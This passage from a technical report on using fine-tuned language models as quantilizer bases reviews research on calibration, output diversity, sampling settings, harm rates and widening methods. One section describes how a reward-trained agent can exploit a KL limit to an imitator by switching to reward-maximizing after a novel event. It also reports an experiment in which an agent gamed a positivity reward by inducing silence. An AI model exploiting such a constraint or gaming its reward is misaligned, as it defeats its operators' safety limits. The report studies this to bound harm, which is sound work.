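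Angell and colleagues also estimated such rates by sampling from a model that gives harmful responses more often than the tested model, then reweighting the samples by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires exact likelihoods, and the sampled model must be able to produce every harmful response that the tested model can. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to spread the samples over many wordings.

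### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Most measurements of calibration use questions with known answers. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by the probability the model gave them, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps.

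Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template |
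|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

The training added 13.1 percentage points on average and the template another 2.7, although accuracy improved. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found an effect in the same direction in all nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three benchmarks). Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its ECE went from 1.2% to 22.3%. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also reports worse calibration in every language tested.

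Released assistants have usually had preference or reinforcement training as well as SFT, so their poor calibration isn't necessarily due to SFT. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three stages of one Mistral-7B lineage. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The pretrained and SFT-only models were better calibrated than the version with DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated.

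Their explanation is based on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, so training with cross-entropy should find that improvement if the model can easily learn it. Training on rewards or preferences doesn't create the same incentive to match frequencies. The argument also applies to SFT, but only for questions like the training data, and only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. The second condition often fails when the model writes out its reasoning. The first can fail after repeated passes over a small dataset, which is consistent with the overconfidence on new problems that Chen, Raventós and colleagues found after SFT on MATH.

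If the developer has released an SFT-only checkpoint, it may therefore be a better base than the finished assistant. But a low ECE is weak evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate for the actions that matter for a quantilizer. Both studies of ECE used ten bins of equal width, so the lowest bin holds every probability from 0 to 10%. If the model gives an action a probability of 0.5% and the right figure is 0.005%, the model is wrong by a factor of 100, but the error in that bin is only about half a percentage point.

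### Whether the model acts as often as people do

The operator can infer a small h from people's good conduct only if the model chooses each action about as often as people do. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is not evidence that it does.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of pretrained and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. They correlated the probability each model gave to each option with what the person did. The pretrained model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. When both models received the same plain-text prompt, the pretrained model was still the better predictor five times as often as the tuned one.

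The tuned models won by about 4 to 1 on one-shot games and 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards what people approve of, which predicts behavior well in simple cases and poorly when retaliation and reputation matter. Similarly, *SimBench* (2025) found that pretrained models came closest to people's answers on questions that divided people, while tuned models did so on questions where people agreed.

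A correlation only shows that the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. A model that gave every harmful act ten times its human frequency could still correlate perfectly. So even the pretrained models' higher correlations don't establish that their frequencies are right. The tuned models' lower correlations are a reason for caution about using them in an agent that acts over many steps.

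Choosing which demonstrations to train on can pull the model away from people's frequencies. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes training on the same human responses with equal weights and with more weight on the responses people preferred. The preference weights made human responses less likely under the model. Shuffling those weights at random among the responses to each prompt lowered the likelihood at least as much, so the cause was the unequal weighting, regardless of which responses it favored. A developer who wants to argue from the conduct of trusted people should therefore keep those people's responses in the proportions in which they gave them. In experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, SFT on thousands of answers per question did bring models close to people's survey answers, but few operators have that much data on trusted people's actions.

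### Good and faulty responses in the tail

A small q directs the search to responses the model seldom gives, so it matters what else is there. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied how models divide probability between valid and invalid ways to continue a text. They call a token valid if at least one acceptable response starts with the text so far plus that token. They use "calibration" in a sense of their own, unrelated to confidence:

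- In order miscalibration, the model ranks some valid tokens below invalid ones.
- In shape miscalibration, its probabilities are out of proportion to the number of valid responses that each token leads to. Typically a few tokens at the head have nearly all the probability, and a long tail mixes valid and invalid tokens.

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The third token is invalid, and the other three each lead to the same number of valid responses. The order is wrong because the invalid token ranks above a valid one. The shape is also wrong, since the first token is 45 times as likely as the last although both lead to the same number of valid responses.

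Two pairs of measures quantify the loss. Validity is the total probability of valid responses, and diversity is exp(H) divided by the number of valid responses, where H is the entropy among them. Diversity is 1 when all valid responses are equally likely. For rules that keep only the top-ranked tokens, precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid responses that can still be sampled. In the example, keeping two tokens gives 100% precision and 67% recall, while keeping all four gives 75% precision and 100% recall.

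#### How small losses compound

Precision and recall for a whole response are the products of their values at each step. An operator who wants high overall precision can therefore admit many invalid tokens at only a few steps. The cutoff has to be strict at every other step, and a strict cutoff discards valid responses if valid and invalid tokens are mixed together in the model's likelihood ranking.

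Banayeeanzade and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, achieving a precision of at least 95% excludes at least a fifth of the remaining valid responses. For an overall precision of 90%, at most two steps can fall below 95%, because three would bring the overall precision below 0.95³, or about 86%. The other 18 steps each keep at most 80%, so at most 0.8^18, or about 1.8%, of the valid responses remain reachable. This holds for any cutoff, even one that adapts at every step.

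A second theorem shows that changing the temperature can't correct the shape of the distribution, even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose each token is r times as likely as the one ranked above it, and only the top two are valid. The invalid tokens then have a total probability of r². Keeping that at or below 1% requires r to be at most 0.1, so the second valid token is at most a tenth as likely as the first. Over ten such steps, diversity is at most about 2%. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the two valid tokens closer together, but it also makes invalid tokens more likely.

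These results count exact wordings, so they overstate the loss of good plans.

#### What the tests found

The researchers tested 14 models. For open-ended tasks, they forced a model to use each candidate token, let it finish the response, and had another language model judge the result. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time. In a story that began with "In", the 208th-ranked token produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", opened a story that got full marks. A token that rare will hardly ever turn up, but good and bad tokens began to mix much higher in the ranking, and the mixing got worse over the three successive tokens they examined.

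Larger models did slightly better, but at 80% precision, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size. The paper plots pretrained and post-trained models together, draws no conclusion about training stages, and leaves the causes to future work. It therefore gives no reason to think SFT causes or fixes the problem.

Some tasks showed only one of the two faults. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step recovered every state without errors, so the model ranked the tokens correctly and only the shape of the distribution was wrong. For lists of random numbers with a limited sum, the same cutoff often failed, so the ranking was wrong too. On one programming problem, correct and incorrect programs were mixed throughout the ranking by likelihood, and a few correct programs had most of the probability.

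#### What this means for a small q

A quantilizer that samples without truncation can still pick rare good actions, but it relies on the utility estimate to distinguish them from faulty ones. Suppose good actions have a total probability of 0.005, and faulty actions with equally high estimated utility have a total probability of 0.02. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a good action 20% of the time. If fine-tuning makes the good actions ten times rarer without changing the probability of the faulty ones, that falls to 2.4%. A smaller q doesn't help, because both groups have the same estimated utility.

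A density threshold doesn't help either when the two groups have similar likelihoods, as the programs did. The operator needs a better scorer, or a base with more good actions relative to convincing bad ones. A person can estimate how serious the problem is by reading a sample of the responses the quantilizer would accept and counting the faulty ones.

### Sampling settings are part of the base

Temperature, top-p and top-k change g and h, so each combination of settings is in effect a new base distribution. The ten-response server example shows how large the change can be when the model picks a whole response in one step.

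A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of deleting the backups rises from 1% to 3.4%, and the combined probability of the two good responses rises from 9% to 14.3%. Base harm more than triples while the probability of a good response grows by about 60%, because a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the rarest actions by the largest factor.

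Top-p keeps the most likely options until their total probability reaches p and gives everything else a probability of zero. With p = 0.9, it excludes both the deletion and the removal of duplicate files, which is the better of the two good responses. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would then free 62.7 gigabytes on average instead of 68.5, but would do no harm. Truncation can thus be a useful safety measure when harmful actions are rarer than good ones, but order miscalibration is a reason not to assume that they are.

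Truncation sets the probability of some actions to exactly zero, so drawing more samples can't recover them. These zeros also break methods that use likelihoods. Reweighting can't recover a response that the sampled model never gives, and the KL divergence from a policy to its base is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base.

In a real model, truncation applies to each token. Top-p with p = 0.9 can make each surviving token up to 1/0.9 times as likely, so a 100-token response can become about 37,000 times as likely as in the untruncated model. This is a worst case, but it means a value of h measured without truncation gives no useful limit on h with truncation.

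In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the Instruct version of Olmo 3, after SFT only, answered harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. When the model always chose the most likely token, 3.0% and 4.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 39.0% and 35.4% for the pretrained model. With top-p at 0.9, the rates stayed between 3.0% and 6.4% up to a temperature of 1.0. At 1.3 they reached 8.3% and 14.1%, at least twice as high as at any temperature up to 1.0. At 1.6 the model produced useless text.

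Moderate settings may therefore do little harm, but the harm may rise sharply beyond some point. That point will differ between models. *SafeChain* (2025) found that one reasoning model's safety score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changes to top-p and top-k made little difference. A single response per prompt is too noisy to locate the point. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that relying on one response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe.

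### Why a KL limit to an imitator can be weak

Training a model to imitate trusted people and then penalizing any departure from the model can fail to produce behavior as safe as theirs. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why, and describes quantilization as a closely related approach.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator reduces the divergence from the trusted people to the imitator, which penalizes the imitator for missing things people do but hardly penalizes it for adding things they never do. Suppose people never delete the backups and the imitator deletes them 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

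#### Unfamiliar situations

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of people's behavior, giving more weight to shorter programs. One such explanation is that people behave as usual until some event E happens and then maximize reward. Until E happens, this explanation makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no amount of earlier data can lower its relative weight. If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the explanation keeps at least 2^−20 of the ordinary explanation's weight, or about one part in a million.

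An agent trained for reward can exploit this by switching to maximizing reward once E happens. The total KL divergence is about 20 bits (14 nats, using natural logarithms), no matter how long the agent continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

A quantilizer over whole transcripts resists this better than a KL limit does. With q = 0.01, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to at most one in 10,000, whereas an agent with a KL budget of 14 nats can adopt the behavior every time. But the quantilizer can still sample harmful acts to which the imitator gives some probability in unfamiliar situations, even if the people the imitator was trained to copy would never commit them. An h measured on familiar prompts doesn't include the probability of those acts.

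#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent a steady half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's transcripts better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of those with the 10-nat agent.

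A behavior with a log-probability of −10 nats under the base distribution has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the imitator gave this simple behavior a far higher probability than it has among people.

The experiment had only a few training runs, and the resulting behavior was rude rather than dangerous. The theory also requires the highest-reward policies to be generally simple, which the experiment didn't show. Its optimization was also stronger than a typical quantilizer's, since q = 0.01 corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The experiment does support considering the KL budget for a whole conversation instead of for each token, because an early change that adds little KL divergence can redirect everything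 after it.

#### An imitator that asks for help

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps a set of models that all explain the demonstrations well. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. In this invented example there are three such models:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
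|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the package cache | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Remove old logs | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Delete the backups | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.21 |

If one of the models is exactly right about the trusted people, the imitator never takes an action more often than they would. A KL limit to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit to the people themselves. If asking for help is harmless, the imitator's expected harm is also at most the people's expected harm, h, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most h divided by q.

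The imitator also gives rare good actions the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns them, which can reduce g sharply. It needs a person available to answer its requests, although the theory shows that these become rarer over time. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to do this computation for a real language model. A few separately trained models could approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that those models cover every plausible explanation.

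### Checks before relying on the probabilities

1. Fix the temperature, top-p, top-k and chat template first, and measure g and h again after any change to them.
2. If the method uses likelihoods, compare the computed values for some short responses with their frequencies in 10,000 draws.
3. Choose the highest acceptable rate of harm t, and look for at least 3/(t·q) samples without a harmful response. One harmful response means that the test needs more samples or a larger q.
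4. Test unfamiliar prompts separately, since good behavior on familiar ones is poor evidence about them.
5. Where trusted people have answered the same prompt many times, compare their frequencies with the model's, especially for long interactions.
6. Have a person read at least 100 responses from the accepted fraction q, and record how many are faulty despite a high score.

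## Widening the fine-tuned model before using it as a base

An operator who finds that SFT has pushed g below q on important prompts can try to widen the model again. The methods below are listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest. Averaging two checkpoints needs no new training, while the last method replaces ordinary instruction tuning.

Widening is worthwhile only if it raises g by a larger factor than h, because an operator who sets q close to g faces a harm ceiling of about h/g. If widening makes good actions ten times as likely and harm three times as likely, that ceiling falls by 70%. If it instead makes harm 20 times as likely, with the same gain in good actions, the ceiling doubles. Most published tests measure something close to g, and only one of the six studies in this section measured harm in its main experiments.

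### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

The simplest option is to keep an earlier checkpoint and draw half of the samples from it and half from the fine-tuned model. On every prompt, g and h are then the averages of the two models' values. Good actions are at least half as likely as under the better model for that prompt, so the operator loses at most one bit of selection and doesn't need to know which model is better.

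Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, average the parameters instead, producing a single model. They save a checkpoint after the first epoch of SFT, continue training for as long as single-sample accuracy improves, and then set each parameter to the mean of its early and late values. The averaged model's g and h need not lie between those of the two checkpoints, and in their tests it often did better than both.

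They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH, then estimated g on each test problem from 100 samples. During ordinary SFT, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. With averaging, pass@1 and pass@k both rose throughout training. On 500 MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote chose among the samples, and the gap widened with more samples.

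A bound in the same paper helps explain the recovery. If the error rate has mean m and variance v across problems, average pass@k is at most 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2). SFT lowered m but raised v, because it pushed problems towards being solved almost always or almost never. Averaging lowered both, whereas sampling the final checkpoint at a temperature of 1.5 lowered v but raised m.

For k = 2 the bound is exact. The even base from the earlier two-prompt example has m = 0.7 and v = 0, which gives 0.51, and the uneven base has m = 0.55 and v = 0.20, which gives 0.495. For large k the bound is very loose. At k = 100 the upper bound on the uneven base's pass rate is almost 1, but the true rate is 0.505, so an operator with a small q still has to check g on each prompt.

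Dang and colleagues also tested a model closer to a finished assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned for five epochs on 114,000 worked answers in mathematics, science and coding. On AIME 2024, its pass@k never fell during training, but grew more slowly after the third epoch. Averaging the third and final checkpoints still improved both pass@1 and pass@k. This is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems.

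None of these experiments measured harm. An early checkpoint may be more harmful because it has had less of the training that made the model safer. In tests by Latif and colleagues, SFT made unsafe answers from Olmo 3 about ten times rarer, so a model that moves even part of the way back toward its pre-SFT state could have a much higher h. It is unknown how much of that improvement comes in the first epoch. The operator can vary the early checkpoint's share from 0.1 to 0.9 without any training, and measure g and h at each setting.

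Later reinforcement learning can undo the widening. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good actions and one bad one, two common algorithms without a KL penalty eventually put all the probability on a single good action. The operator should measure the model after the last training stage.

### Training on answers that avoid repetition

A tuned model may give the same plan every time and still be able to name others when asked for something different. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, use this ability in a method they call DRY-SFT:

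1. For each problem, the model writes five solutions in sequence. From the second onwards, the prompt shows all the earlier solutions and asks for a different approach.
2. The developer removes the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on each solution as an answer to the plain problem.

Nobody checks whether the solutions are correct. The second stage trains the model towards the average of five distributions, one for each position in the sequence. Suppose a good plan has a probability of 0.001 in each of the first four positions and 0.2 in the fifth, where the prompt already shows four more common plans. A perfect fit would raise the plan's probability on the plain prompt from 0.001 to 0.041.

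The researchers applied this to the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on three sets of programming problems, drawing 200 samples per problem. As a control, they used the same training on five solutions that the model had written independently.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@100, DRY-SFT | pass@100, control | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | +10.8 points | +0.7 | 18 | 0 |
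| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | +12.5 points | +1.8 | 54 | 3 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | +12.4 points | −3.4 | 172 | 34 |

In total, the model solved 244 of the 600 problems that it had previously failed in all 200 attempts, and lost 37 that it had solved. The benefit came from asking for a different approach, since the control, extra training on the model's own answers, did almost nothing. The average g fell slightly, as pass@1 shows, but DRY-SFT was ahead with only two or three samples. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 this is a good trade, because 200 samples will usually include a good answer wherever g is at least 0.01.

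In the main experiment, Fithian and colleagues trained the model on its own attempts at the test problems. When they trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose, from 88.8% to 95.6% on HumanEval+, from 75.1% to 88.1% on MBPP+, and from 52.3% to 69.6% on DS-1000.

Raising the original model's temperature recovered part of the gain. On HumanEval+, its pass@100 peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, compared with 96.0% for DRY-SFT at 0.8, although the confidence intervals overlap. Its correct programs also differed less in structure, with an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.264 for DRY-SFT. Coverage dropped steeply near a temperature of 3.0.

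Shorter sequences take less compute and reduce accuracy less. With two solutions per problem, pass@100 rose by 8 to 10 points, and pass@1 hardly changed on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On DS-1000, pass@1 still fell by 4.6 points.

The method suits models whose outputs have narrowed a lot. Across nine models, the variety of a model's correct programs before training explained 65% of the differences in how much pass@100 changed. The six least varied models gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points, while some of the others lost coverage. An operator can measure this variety with ten samples per problem before deciding whether to train.

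Fithian and colleagues tested only programming and did not measure harm. Asking for "something different" can bring out harmful plans as easily as good ones. If the probability of deleting the backups also starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.1 in the fifth position, the perfect fit gives that action a probability of 0.021. Good actions are then 41 times as likely as before and the harmful one 21 times as likely, so h/g has halved. But an operator who keeps the old q faces a harm ceiling 21 times as high.

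Filtering the training answers might avoid much of this. When the researchers kept only correct solutions, they discarded a third of the solutions on HumanEval+ and nearly three quarters on DS-1000. Pass@1 improved by one to two points, while pass@100 changed by +0.1, −0.6 and +3.2 points on the three benchmarks. The gain in coverage therefore doesn't depend on keeping every answer, so a developer could try discarding the harmful ones. No one has tested a filter for harm with this method.

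### Changing the loss

A developer who controls the original fine-tuning can repeat it with a loss that narrows the model less. Chen, Raventós and colleagues did this by limiting the model's confidence in whole answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko work with single tokens and blame two causes for the narrowing: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets alternatives that it learned in pretraining. Their loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), has a part for each. For a demonstrated token with probability p, it is

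loss = −w(p) · β · ln(p_β), with w(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·ln(p).

Here p_β is the token's probability after sharpening, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. The researchers use β = 0.8 and γ = 3, and treat w as a constant when computing the gradient.

The sharpening is meant to reduce forgetting. It comes from GEM, an earlier loss by Li and colleagues that Klypa and Cherednichenko prove is equivalent to cross-entropy on sharpened probabilities. Because the loss is computed only on the sharpened probabilities, the model can fit the data while its actual distribution stays flatter. Where the data split 90 to 10 between two tokens, a perfect fit without w gives them actual probabilities of about 85% and 15%. A token 1,000 times rarer than another in the data is about 250 times rarer in the model. This perfect fit is the same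 as sampling an ordinary model at a temperature of 1.25, so it would raise the probability of rare harmful tokens as much as that of rare good ones. Actual fine-tuning stops well before a perfect fit and reaches a different model.

The weight w is meant to stop the model from neglecting rare patterns. It is 1.29 when p is 0.1, 0.38 when p is 0.5 and 0.004 when p is 0.9, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently have little effect on training.

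Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general models on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca instruction dataset. They measured how much the wording of ten responses overlapped on short everyday questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Mistral-12B, the overlap was 12.7 before fine-tuning, 44.5 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 21.2 after fine-tuning with TOFU. A language model rated the quality of the answers 4.2 out of 5 with cross-entropy and 4.0 with TOFU.

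They also fine-tuned three mathematics models and drew 16 answers per problem. TOFU had the highest coverage on all three benchmarks for every model. With Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, the share of MinervaMath problems solved at least once rose from 30.9% to 38.6%, while average accuracy fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers sampled TOFU at a temperature of 0.3 and cross-entropy at 1.0. They lowered TOFU's temperature because its results varied too much between runs at 1.0. An operator who uses TOFU for long reasoning would probably have to lower the temperature too, and should measure g and h at that setting.

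This is the only study here that measured harm. The table shows how often two models that already had safety training complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Each test used 100 requests, with ten responses to each.

| Model and test | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, Malicious Instruct | 54.4% | 61.9% | 56.8% |
| Phi-4-14B, Malicious Instruct | 49.3% | 56.7% | 52.4% |
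| Qwen-3-8B, HarmBench | 82.2% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4-14B, HarmBench | 79.4% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU does not raise the rate for these models, but they report rises of 2.4 and 3.1 points on Malicious Instruct and mixed results on HarmBench. Differences this small could be due to chance, though GEM's rises of about 7 points on Malicious Instruct are less likely to be. If TOFU's increases are real, they raise h on harmful requests by about 5%, much less than the gain in coverage on MinervaMath. But the harm and mathematics tests used different models, so nobody has measured both changes in the same model. All these rates are also far too high for a trusted base that might receive harmful requests.

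#### Weighting tokens by the original model

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cross-entropy loss but gives more weight to demonstrated tokens that were already plausible under the model before SFT. One version multiplies each token's loss by that token's original probability. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the original probabilities of the token and all others no more likely than it, and ignores the token if the total is below one half. If the original model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the 0.3 token has a total of 0.6 and is kept, while the 0.2 token has a total of 0.3 and is ignored.

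The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | 16 attempts | Qwen3-8B-Base, one attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% | 39.2% | 65.6% |

PriFT-mass thus avoided nearly all of the coverage loss on one model and increased coverage on the other. The weights must come from the frozen original model. An otherwise identical method that takes them from the model as it trains reached only 53.9% with 16 attempts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because tokens that start out likely get more weight, become even more likely and crowd out the rest.

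The main experiments cover mathematics, code and medical questions. They don't measure harm, though PriFT's design gives a specific reason to measure it. Much of what makes a tuned model safer is behavior that the pretrained model seldom shows, such as declining a request or asking before deleting something. PriFT may give less weight to the tokens that begin such responses. If so, the model would keep its good actions but also more of its original harmful behavior.

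### Training the model to match a distribution

The remaining two methods train a model to produce each answer at a target frequency. This is closer to what a quantilizer's base should do, provided the targets match how often people the operator trusts give each answer.

#### Calibration fine-tuning

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, train existing models to draw random numbers from a mathematical distribution named in the prompt. The "soft" version of the method trains the model on the correct probabilities for every next token. For example, if the whole numbers from 1 to 12 are equally likely and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because four of the numbers start with 1 (1, 10, 11 and 12). After that 1, the model should stop or write 0, 1 or 2, each with probability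 1/4. The "hard" version draws numbers from the target distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary cross-entropy, using about ten times as many training steps.

Across 12 models, both versions cut the error on unfamiliar distributions by a median factor of two to four. Training on numbers also affected the models' answers in ordinary language. The researchers asked for random cities, animals, foods and other items, and counted the first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. For Qwen3-14B, soft training raised this count from 3.5 to 536, and the share of distinct answers among 100 samples from 10.9% to 49.1%. That share fell for three of the smaller models.

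More variety wasn't always useful. On NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both different and good, scores improved for eight of the 12 models, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 even though it gave more distinct answers. The clearest decline was in arithmetic reasoning, with substantial losses on GSM8K. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers teaches models to answer briefly instead of reasoning first.

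The main experiments don't measure harm, and an even spread of probability would be a dangerous target for a quantilizer's base model. In the ten-response server example, giving every response a probability of 0.1 raises the share of the two good responses from 9% to 20%, but it also raises the probability of deleting the backups from 1% to 10%. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer would then delete the backups half the time, and its expected harm would rise from 5 to 50. Nobody has checked whether calibration fine-tuning flattens the choice between practical plans like this, so an operator should check before using it.

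#### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained model and replaces the usual instruction data with more than 90 tasks on which answers naturally vary, such as survey responses, individual preferences and random draws. Each training sequence has a description of the task followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. For the first output, the model has only the description, so cross-entropy rewards it for covering everything the source might produce. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones. Training lasts a single epoch, which limits overconfidence.

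The researchers tested three model families on 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, drawing 100 responses per task. With only a description in the prompt, the usual instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but repeated themselves heavily. The pretrained models gave varied answers, but fewer than 20% were valid. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those valid answers were distinct.

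| Model family | Distinct valid answers, Spectrum Tuning | Better of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 | 24.0 |

The average g therefore fell a little compared with the instruction-tuned models, while the number of different good answers rose a great deal.

Spectrum Tuning also improved the frequencies. On seven unfamiliar datasets, mostly of human responses, the instruction-tuned models were further from the true distribution than the pretrained ones in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were closer than the pretrained ones in 10 of the 21, about equal in 10 and further in one. An operator who wants to argue that h is small because trusted people rarely cause harm needs the model's frequencies to match those people's. Records of trusted administrators'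 past actions could serve as the examples in the prompt, although a model that matches survey answers may not match what administrators do to a server.

The drawback is weaker general ability. Sorensen and colleagues found that their models performed about as well as pretrained models on standard benchmarks, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. The models also often failed to follow precise instructions such as a word limit. On one of two sets of open-ended chat prompts, they produced no more distinct valid answers than a pretrained model with four examples in its prompt.

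The main experiments don't measure harm here either, and starting from pretrained weights gives up whatever safety the instruction tuning added. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether companies can offer models like these while maintaining safety constraints. One of their side experiments suggests a compromise, which is to apply Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned weights. The resulting models matched the target distributions just as well on average, and gave 33 distinct valid answers from a description alone, compared with 37 from the pretrained start and 12 without Spectrum Tuning. Whether any of the original safety survives that training is untested.

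### Measuring again after widening

Each of these methods produces a new base distribution, so earlier measurements of g and h no longer apply. To remeasure g, the operator can rerun the same prompts and check which have moved above or below q.

Changes in h are harder to detect. If the original model causes harm once in 10,000 responses, it takes about 180,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled. Testing the widened model directly against the highest acceptable rate of harm usually takes fewer responses, about 30,000 in the earlier example.

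Before running the full test, the operator can collect known harmful and known good responses to the same prompts and compute how much likelier each has become under the widened model. If the harmful responses have gained more than the good ones, the widening has probably made the base worse, and the operator can reject that version without running the full test. A favorable result is much weaker evidence, because the widened model may also have begun to produce harmful responses that nobody has collected.

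## Weighing lost utility against the reduction in expected harm

A narrower base is worth using if fine-tuning has reduced the frequency of harm by a larger factor than the frequency of good actions. This rule follows from the harm bound and the quantilizer's success formula, not from experiments. It assumes that the scorer ranks every good response above every response that isn't good. Here, a response is good if it does the task, even if it also does hidden harm, so benefit and harm are counted separately.

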